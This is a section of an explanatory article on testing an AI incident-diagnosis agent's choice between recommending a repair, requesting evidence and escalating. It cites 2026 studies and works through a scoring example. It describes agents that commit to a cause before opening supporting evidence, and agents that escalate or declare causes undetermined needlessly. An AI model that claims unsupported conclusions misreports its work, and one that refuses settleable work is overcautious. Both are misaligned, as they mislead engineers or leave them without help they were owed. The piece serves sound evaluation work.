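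Some evidence suggests that such training carries over to new tasks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid necessary details from programming and database tasks and let agents ask a simulated person for them. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks when it had every detail and 39% when it had to decide what to ask. The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a small reward for each useful question and a smaller penalty for each useless one. Training on either kind of task improved its questions on the other. Training on single questions may carry over less well. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to abstain and name what was missing, but 44% of its investigations on Nautil ended without a verdict.

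### A test the shop could run

The shop can build its own test with the copy of its database that it uses to measure fault signatures. Engineers cause 60 slowdowns, half with a bad query and half with slow disks, and prepare three versions of each:

| Version | Stock control's response times | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Shown at the start | Recommend the right repair |
| Resolvable | Available on request | Read them, then recommend the right repair |
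| Structural | Blocked, along with every other check that would separate the causes | Escalate |

The versions differ only in what the agent can find out, like the paired tasks of Liu and colleagues. Every service in the test should appear equally often in all three versions, so that the agent can't guess the answer from the service's name. The shop should also add a control version of each resolvable case that blocks an irrelevant log. Otherwise an agent could pass by escalating whenever something is blocked.

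The instructions must include the losses and the list of approved repairs. Without them, an agent that undoes the release at 60% confidence might be acting reasonably, even though escalating is the better choice under the losses used earlier.

Someone has to check that the structural cases are undecidable. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) had people review 250 test cases designed to contain related but insufficient evidence, and 10.8% of the cases failed the review. They also found that a model trained on cases with an empty evidence field recognised all cases of that kind, but none with related, insufficient evidence. The shop's structural cases should therefore contain plenty of relevant logs that fit both causes.

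The shop should then record three scores and keep them apart.

A **wrong commitment** is a wrong repair in any version, or any repair at all in a structural case. A repair also counts if the agent recommended it before obtaining evidence that separates the causes, even if the repair turns out to be right. *DataTrace* (2026) warns that an agent can name the correct cause without opening any of the supporting evidence. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) scores such premature conclusions with a program that compares the verdict with the log of completed checks, so no language model has to judge them.

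**Needless escalations** are escalations in the unambiguous and resolvable versions. The overall escalation rate does not separate them from justified ones. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), one model declared the cause undetermined in 42 of 89 server cases, while another using the same method gave an answer in 85 of 90. The method's shortlist contained the true cause only 58% of the time, so some of the undetermined verdicts may have been justified, but nobody can tell how many without knowing which cases the evidence could settle.

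**Handoff quality.** For each correct escalation, a program can check that the record keeps both causes open, cites only evidence the agent read, and names stock control as the deciding check. An engineer who hasn't seen the cases should also read a sample of the records and write down what they would do next for each. If the shop uses language models as judges, it should use at least two and compare agents only on scores from the same judge.

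Suppose two agents produce these results on the 180 main cases:

| Score | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong commitments | 30 | 6 |
| Needless escalations | 6 | 30 |
| Correct escalations | 35 | 56 |
| Of those, records that name the deciding check | 33 | 18 |

Each agent handled 144 of the 180 cases correctly, or 80%. If a wrong commitment carries a penalty of 30 and a needless escalation a penalty of 10, Agent 1's mistakes total 960 and Agent 2's total 480. But two thirds of Agent 2's handoff records would leave the engineer to work out the next check. The shop could fix that with a template that lists the blocked checks, which is much easier than training Agent 1 to withhold a recommendation when the evidence doesn't separate the causes.

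The results need baselines and a margin of error. The shop should calculate what an agent would score by always escalating, by always naming the release, or by looking only at the service's name. An agent that makes no wrong commitment in sixty structural cases could still make one in up to 5% of such cases, at 95% confidence. With 23 cases, that limit would be 12%.

The shop should repeat the test whenever it switches models, even within the same family. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that Qwen3.5-9B switched from escalating to acting at about 56% accuracy, while the largest Qwen3.5 model they tested did so at 81%.
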